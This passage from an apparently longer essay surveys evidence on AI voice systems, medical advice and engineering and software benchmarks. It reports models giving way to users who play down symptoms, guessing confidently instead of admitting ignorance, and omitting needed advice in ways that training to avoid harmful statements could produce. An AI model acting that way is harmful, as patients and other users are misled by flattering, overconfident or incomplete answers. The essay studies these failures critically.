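Voice systems have improved quickly since Lin and colleagues' tests. Artificial Analysis scores them on spoken reasoning questions, turn-taking, and a newer version of the customer-service tasks.

| System | Reasoning | Turn-taking | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 19.1% | 91.0% | not given |
| GPT Realtime, August 2025 | 83.3% | 93.9% | 30.4% |
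| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 71.8% | 96.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 89.0% | 97.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% |
| Phonic 1.1 | 99.5% | not given | 82.8% |

The reasoning questions are much easier than Lin and colleagues' mathematics problems. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) explains that they are spoken versions of questions from an older text benchmark. GPT Realtime got 83.3% of them right in August 2025, about when Lin and colleagues found that it could solve only 6.1% of their problems. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 therefore don't show how today's voice systems would do on competition mathematics.

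PersonaPlex handles the rhythm of conversation well but gets four out of five reasoning questions wrong. That fits Brooks's warning against inferring a machine's competence from one performance.

A smaller gap could have several causes, and the table distinguishes two of them. Letting GPT-Realtime-2 reason more raised its reasoning score by almost 25 percentage points but barely changed its turn-taking. Replacing the Sol model behind GPT-Live-1's voice with Astra, at a higher reasoning setting, raised the customer-service score by 15 points. The voice model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model behind it. ChatGPT's users got a similar upgrade in July 2026. The previous voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era (Willison, 2026).

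Closing the gap would make a model's reasoning available to anyone who can talk to it, which would make the product much more useful. But it would only bring the voice version up to the level of the text version. If learning to speak improved reasoning itself, written answers should get better too.

*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this on Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. After training on written problems alone, the model answered 83.76% of written questions and 76.86% of spoken ones correctly. When the training included speech, its score on spoken questions rose to 79.57%, while its score on written questions was almost unchanged at 83.56%.

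## Why can a model pass medical exams and still give poor medical advice?

An exam question includes every fact needed to answer it and usually a list of possible answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache may leave out the symptom that matters, and then has to make sense of the reply. Language models are extremely good at exams and much less reliable as advisers, although some of the best-known failures involve models that companies have since replaced.

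In 2020 the health-technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical assistant. Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire report in *Doctor GPT-3* that the model found the charge for an X-ray in an insurance table but couldn't add up the charges for several scans. It also missed a blood clot in the lung and told a mock patient that suicide was a good idea. They concluded that collections of narrow models still did better than "a single, very ambitious approach".

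General models soon learned to pass the exams. The usual benchmark, MedQA, takes its questions from medical licensing exams and has a pass mark of about 60%. By 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, described models' scores on such exams as nearly perfect. Bean, who also led the review of 445 AI benchmarks, ran a randomised trial with these colleagues to test whether that knowledge helps the public.

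### When members of the public ask

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

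| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named one, about 47% of the control group did.

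Some of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. GPT-4o named a relevant condition far less often when a user described the problem than when it was given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed and a doctor would have asked for. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

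Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, users left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models made this mistake easy to make, because they suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Users' final lists were right 38.7% of the time, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

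The models were also inconsistent. Two users sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and it told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the user sent to the emergency room described the worst headache ever and mentioned twice that it was sudden. Bean said that very small changes in wording make a very big difference.

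Exam scores would not have predicted any of this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. MedQA may measure medical knowledge well, but it has little construct validity as a test of how much a chatbot helps people. AI-simulated patients were not a good substitute for the participants either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

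The participants were role-playing for £2.25, so they may have taken less care than real patients would, but fear might make real patients worse at describing their symptoms. The larger limitation is that all the models are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether users would benefit.

Newer models can ask questions. *ELICITED* (2026) describes an experiment in which models acted as triage clinicians and had up to ten rounds to question a simulated patient. They asked mostly about the main complaint, the nature of the symptoms and pain. But the researchers assigned them that role, and simulated patients may be easier to interview than real ones.

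Models have tended to commit to an answer too early when they lack information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a JAMA Network Open study that tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok in 2025 on 29 cases based on a medical reference book. The opening information could be as brief as a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Given only this opening information, the models often jumped to conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time.

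### How urgent is it?

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor. Clinicians call the decision about how soon someone needs care "triage". Under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means treating it as more urgent than it is.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an audit of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and tested 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. It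 recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of the emergencies, and it recommended seeing a doctor or going to an emergency department in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care.

The 51.6% comes from 64 responses to four cases, which covered two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the patient. Combining the two sets gives a rate of 17%. Neither figure is a general rate for emergencies, because the researchers chose which conditions to include.

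The asthma errors came from giving a warning sign too little weight, not from missing knowledge. ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide in the blood as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Some of the errors may also come from the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter as the answer, banned clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) changed the format and gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

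| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In every one of those under-triaged emergencies, the model had recommended care the same day. The graders had to record this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had nothing closer, so free text appeared to make the models more dangerous. Same-day care may still be too slow for someone who needs an emergency department, but it is much safer than care in two days. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, having to pick a letter made the advice worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers and in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter.

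Even the right answers are open to dispute. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review 15 of the answers that were hardest to grade, and the physician's judgement fell within the official range for only six.

OpenAI made a related objection to the audit, saying it had designed the tool for back-and-forth conversation, not a single reply to a fixed scenario, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*. That is a fair criticism of the method, but conversation doesn't guarantee better advice. Participants in the Oxford trial could send as many messages as they liked, and important information still didn't get across.

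Other audits from 2026 found lower rates of missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 psychiatric cases, each described in one long message with all the relevant facts. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised a severe decline but treated it as less urgent because the person had no active plans for suicide or violence.

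Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time. A chatbot could catch every emergency by sending everyone to hospital, so a low rate of under-triage is impressive only if over-triage is also low.

Newer models were not consistently better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points in one family and by 6.8 in another, but fell slightly in the other two.

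Respiratory questions produced fewer false alarms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 each overstated the urgency in between 5% and 8% of responses. ChatGPT-5.5 understated it in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk questions, those rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%.

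People find triage difficult too. The 50 clinicians who rated the psychiatric cases agreed with one another on the level only 63.1% of the time. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses and chatbots with physicians, who set the reference level for about 1,500 children. Nurses matched the physicians in 53.1% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. Some of the "errors" by both nurses and chatbots will have been reasonable disagreements.

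### What the advice leaves out

Medical advice can be accurate and still be dangerous because of what it omits. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and updated it with newer models in 2026. It contains 100 cases adapted from real messages in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as harm by commission.

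The main score combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate. Recall, *R*, is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that recommends only good actions but leaves out half of those needed has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. In both measures, an action with severe consequences counts 24 times as much as one with mild consequences.

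Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The harm rates are judgements about what could happen if a doctor followed the advice and did nothing else, not counts of injured patients. The automated grader also often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it but not stated it.

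Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. That comparison matters most where specialists are hard to reach, and less for someone who could see a doctor tomorrow but decides not to because a chatbot reassured them.

*IatroBench* (2026) reports the same imbalance using a different scoring system. Across the six models tested, average harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average harm by commission never exceeded 0.61. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Training a model mainly to avoid saying anything harmful could produce this pattern, because saying less is an easy way to avoid harmful statements.

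The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error in Wu and colleagues' tests. They search medical articles and guidelines before answering, so missing knowledge may still explain some of the general models' omissions. But prompting the general models to be thorough also improved their scores, which suggests that they had left out information they could have provided. The clinical tools are specialised, but they use language models, unlike the separate narrow programs that Riera and colleagues favoured in 2020.

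### When doctors use the models

The best evidence for AI medical advice comes from giving it to doctors. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States and gave each six of the cases. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, chosen at random, could consult GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. They wrote better plans when they had access to AI.

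The gain was modest, and the physicians still scored below many of the models working alone. As in the Oxford trial, they often left out good suggestions from the AI. Physicians who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. If they had added every appropriate suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The scoring rewards completeness, which favours a model that can list 20 actions in seconds, so the gap may overstate how much better the models' judgement is.

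Doctors are better placed than the public to recognise a good suggestion from a chatbot. But the physicians also used a newer model, from 2026, while the Oxford participants used models from 2024, so some of the difference in how much each group benefited may come from the models.

Evidence from working clinics is also encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software included an AI safety check made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't show a clear improvement in how patients fared, and OpenAI sells the model it tested.

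OpenAI also developed HealthBench, which is closer to real advice than a licensing exam. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes it as 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. When OpenAI introduced it in May 2025, GPT-4o scored 32% and the newer o3 scored 60%, so the Oxford trial probably understates what later models can do. But ChatGPT Health still under-triaged the asthma cases, even though OpenAI developed it alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency triage.

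### Giving way to the user

A good adviser sometimes has to tell people what they don't want to hear. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, this raised the share of responses that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%. But 30 of the 32 responses that changed stayed within the acceptable range, and there was no significant effect in clear cases.

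Users can also steer a model without meaning to. Some Oxford participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the answers they were likely to get.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion but wanted to continue the treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives as reasons to proceed cautiously with the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and consulting her cancer specialist and an allergist. Respecting a patient's wishes is part of good medicine, but Gemini mistakenly gave her wishes more weight than the danger.

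### Guessing

When a model can't work out an answer, most exams reward it for making one up. On a question with five options, a blind guess earns a fifth of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that the major AI benchmarks had given developers the same incentive, and introduced a test that penalises wrong answers.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions in six fields. Health is one of the fields, along with law, business and others. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

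$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so 59% is not the share of Astra's answers that were wrong.

Even Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score, often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and the other 9% or so are partly right or unanswered. Of the 21% it doesn't get right, it therefore answers about 12 out of 21 wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57%.

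A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%. How readily a model guesses seems to depend heavily on training, and developers can change it quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that the problem has worsened.

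These rates cover all six fields, so they don't measure how often chatbots invent medical facts. Weilnhammer and colleagues offer more direct evidence that chatbots can be overconfident about medicine. They asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each psychiatric decision, and the chatbots answered "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies the chatbots missed. Those ratings would not have helped a worried relative tell which replies to doubt.

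### Which failures count against generality?

If Gemini 3.1 Pro recommends emergency care in free text but not when it has to pick a multiple-choice answer, a better test would fix the failure without changing the model. Such a failure is weak evidence about how the model would advise a patient, although a person would rarely change their advice so completely because of the answer format.

Other failures come from the product. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in none of the 16 responses when the case included normal test results and in all 16 when it didn't. The advice was equally urgent in both versions. The unreliable banner is a serious safety problem, but it is weak evidence about the model's general intelligence. The same is true of a chatbot that lists several possible conditions when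 it could state one clear course of action.

A model's failure to ask for missing information is harder to classify. A designer can instruct a model to ask questions, as in the *ELICITED* experiment, but a generally intelligent adviser should notice an important gap without being told to look for one. Burnell and colleagues would class this ability under metacognition and social cognition. Licensing exams barely test either, so a model can get an excellent score and still have a jagged profile.

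The clearest evidence against generality comes from cases where the model had all the facts and still gave bad advice, such as the missed psychiatric emergencies, or where it presented a guess as knowledge. But AGI is usually defined as human-level performance, which allows for some mistakes. ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians about sick children more often than nurses did, and many models wrote better plans than generalist physicians. On written cases with complete information, the best models may already meet the human standard. There is much weaker evidence that they meet it when talking with a frightened person who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

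Passing a medical exam demonstrates much broader ability than cloning a voice, since the exam covers thousands of facts and requires some reasoning. Yet exam scores still failed to predict how well people would do with a chatbot's help. Repeating the Oxford trial with a model from late 2026 would show how much of that failure came from the old models. If users now did nearly as well as the model alone, the old models would have caused most of the problem. If users still named a relevant condition only a third of the time, better exam scores would be doing little for the people who need the advice.

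## Where do models still fail at engineering, and how fast are the failures disappearing?

An engineering design is easier to judge than medical advice, because someone can simulate or build it to see whether it works. In 2025 the best model failed about two thirds of the problems in one broad design test, and a machinist who tried several leading models found that none could plan how to make a simple brass part. By November 2026 a model had designed working electronic gadgets, and the best models could finish many programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Models have improved less evenly at physical work than at software.

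### Designs that a simulator can check

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design problems in nine fields. Graduate students and researchers wrote the problems, and faculty members reviewed them. Most such problems have no single right answer. For instance, infinitely many controllers can keep a stirred tank at a steady temperature, so a grader can't check the model's design against an answer key.

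The model gives its design as code or a list of settings, and a program tests it, often in the simulation software that engineers in that field use. For a controller, the program might measure how fast the temperature reaches its target, how far it overshoots and how long it takes to settle. A design can earn partial credit, but it passes only if it meets every requirement. Each problem has a reference design that passes, so all are solvable.

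Guo and colleagues gave twelve models three attempts at each problem. The table compares GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with o3, a model released in April 2025 that reasons at length before answering and had the highest pass rate of the twelve.

| Field | Problems | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 27% | 63% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 18% | 41% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 20% | 40% |
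| Control systems | 18 | 19% | 35% |
| Structures | 13 | 26% | 31% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 4% | 25% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 0% | 24% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 10% | 21% |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| All fields | 101 | 16% | 34% |

The overall pass rate more than doubled in under a year. Scores for individual fields are rough because some fields have only five problems, but all twelve models scored zero on analog circuits. Analog circuits handle signals that vary continuously, such as a microphone's output. Designing one largely means making trade-offs, since a change that makes an amplifier faster may also make it noisier or use more power.

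Guo and colleagues read the failed answers of three models and sorted the errors by cause. Between 55% and 67% of the errors came from missing engineering knowledge or breaking a requirement stated in the problem, while at most 9% were arithmetic mistakes.

They also did much better when they got feedback on their designs. On 71 of the problems, the researchers returned each design to the model with its score and the simulation's output, and asked for an improved version. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. Engineers rarely submit a design they haven't tested, so the 34% probably understates what o3 could have done with the usual software. But the feedback came from the same program that scored the designs, which is more help than engineers would get on a real project. The pass rate for analog circuits stayed at zero even after ten rounds.

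### Planning to machine a brass part

Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines, has been giving leading models the same task since GPT-4 came out. He shows them a small brass part and asks for a plan to make it on a computer-controlled lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool, and a computer-controlled mill, which cuts with a spinning tool. Karvonen says in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025) that most machinists in a small workshop would consider the job routine.

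The part is a rod 3/16 of an inch (about 5 millimetres) thick and more than ten times as long. It has two flat faces and some threaded holes near one end, and another hole drilled across it near the other.

Most models failed at the geometry. They overlooked the flats or the holes, or described holes that weren't there, although many of them scored as well as some human experts on MMMU, a benchmark of visual reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better and identified most of the main features on about one attempt in four, but it always missed the rounded corners of the flats, which a machinist needs to notice to choose the right cutter.

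Even when Gemini had read the part more or less correctly, its plan would have failed on the lathe. A rod this slender bends away from the tool or vibrates against it, which spoils the surface and the dimensions. Gemini didn't mention the problem, though machinists take special care once a part is more than three times as long as it is thick. When Karvonen raised it, Gemini suggested the textbook remedy of supporting the free end with a tailstock, but the pressure of a tailstock can make a thin brass rod bow.

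Karvonen's own solution is to start with a much thicker bar, perhaps three quarters of an inch, and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part near the tool. Mentors teach this method in the workshop, although standard guidelines recommend several light passes.

The order of operations was worse, because it included an impossible step. Gemini typically clamped one end of the rod in a block, milled the flats and holes at the other end, then turned the block by 90 degrees to drill the cross-hole. But the cross-hole belongs in the clamped end, which the block still covers after it is turned.

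Gemini also sometimes measured positions from the raw end of the bar instead of from a surface already cut to size, so any error in that rough end would shift every feature in the second operation. Some of the plans implied that the finished part would drop off the lathe, which could damage its delicate threads. A machinist might instead leave a small nub of metal and snap the part off by hand.

This is one judge's assessment of one part, and Karvonen gives no scores that would measure progress precisely. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out days later, saw the part more accurately but still reasoned badly about how to make it. All these models are now several generations old, so the case is more useful for explaining the failures than for judging current performance.

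Karvonen blames a lack of data. Programmers leave code and a record of every change, whereas much of what machinists know never gets written down. Learning by trial and error is also slow and expensive. Karvonen did thousands of dollars' worth of damage as a beginner, and badly applied waterproofing may not cause rot for years. But machining could be one of the easier physical trades for AI, because existing software can simulate most of its operations accurately.

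### Hardware in 2026

The most striking recent result is in electronics, where Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model designed three working devices from scratch. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), they were a virtual pet, a speakerphone and a voice-assistant hub, and the designs covered the circuit boards, component choices and built-in software.

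A gadget that works on a bench has passed a harder test than a simulation. But three successes are weak evidence about the failure rate unless we know how many designs the model attempted. They also don't show that the weakness in analog circuits has gone, because the EngDesign problems were about designing the circuits inside a chip, while a designer of circuit boards can buy finished chips and connect them.

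EconoTimes also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on BenchCAD 2.1, a public 3D benchmark. Computer-aided design (CAD) describes a shape precisely enough for someone to manufacture it. Skill at CAD would help with the first stage of Karvonen's task, but even a perfect CAD model of the brass part doesn't show where to clamp it.

Models have improved quickly at robotics in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran that test itself. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of new models, found the steadiest gains where a model gives a robot high-level commands and other software handles the movement. When models controlled the movement directly, only some new ones were clearly better than their predecessors. The models still failed when they had to remember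 a space reliably, work out where they were in it, or carry out a long plan without checking along the way.

Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes a related failure. In its test, BuilderBench, an agent has to discover how to build things from simulated blocks. As of March 2026, agents based on some of the strongest language models couldn't solve the hard tasks. The researchers suspect that the agents tried too few things with the blocks and considered too few ideas. A machinist working on the slender-rod problem would also expect to experiment.

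### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The most widely quoted measure for software is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In an example from emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a certain Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip. A model that succeeds at tasks of that length half the time has a horizon of eight hours, even if each attempt takes it twenty minutes.

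To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

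tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points put *b* at about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore a point on a gentle slope, and a model can fail well below it and succeed well above it.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
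| Best model | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November.

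METR's first study found that the horizon had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR had to keep adding harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so they do little to distinguish models that can complete nearly all of them. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The 27-hour figure is based on even newer and longer tasks.

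### How far to trust the curve

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, this was roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't discount the rise since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

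The human times are uncertain too. METR averaged the successful human attempts and treated the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty back in and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 hours to 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, a bias that remains untested.

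A bigger question is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied.

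Some of that gap may come from the comparison. Naam's expected horizons are conversions from a different index, not METR's measurements, and employees may give AI the jobs they are stuck on. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Work in a company depends on knowledge of the project, the colleagues and the unstated aims, and a benchmark task has to leave most of that out so that every tester starts with the same information. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, when it measures software tasks.

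### Passing the tests and being good enough to merge

Most coding benchmarks run automatic tests on the model's code. Before accepting a change to a project, a human maintainer also checks whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to alter later.

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source projects. In a study described in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, citing poor quality and disregard for the project's conventions. If the same were true of METR's tasks, GPT-5 would have produced acceptable work on about 40% of 25-minute tasks instead of 80%. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only an illustration of how much success rates could fall if work had to satisfy maintainers as well as pass tests.

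A rejection shouldn't count too heavily against a model. Maintainers also send back plenty of code written by people, who normally fix it and resubmit. Conventions are easy to describe, so a model that ignores them may just need better instructions. It would be more worrying if models couldn't tell good code from bad even after a reviewer explained the difference.

Models still have room to improve on the newer coding benchmarks. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3%.

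### Projects that people paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole freelance jobs. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about eleven and a half hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare the two results, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good from a client's point of view.

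The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Scores then rose unevenly, as Anthropic's table from November 2026 shows.

| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

More than half of the rise came with one model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table also shows large gains for that model in reading charts, from 44.8% to 73.4%, and in simulated robotics. Better vision may have helped with the freelance projects, because an agent has to see an error in a drawing to correct it. Anthropic doesn't offer that explanation, and the figures aren't enough to confirm it.

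The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio, images, writing and gathering web data, where narrow skills such as generating a sound or a picture were worth money because they made up most of the job. The failures included damaged files, missing pieces, amateurish work and inconsistencies, such as a building that changed its appearance from one view to the next. These faults mattered most in projects where many parts have to agree, such as architecture, CAD and games. The 41.3% covers all kinds of project, so it doesn't show how many of these faults remain, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on almost six projects in ten.

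Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those whose results take months to judge. For the jobs it includes, someone has already turned a vague request into a brief.

### Does it matter whether a program can check the answer?

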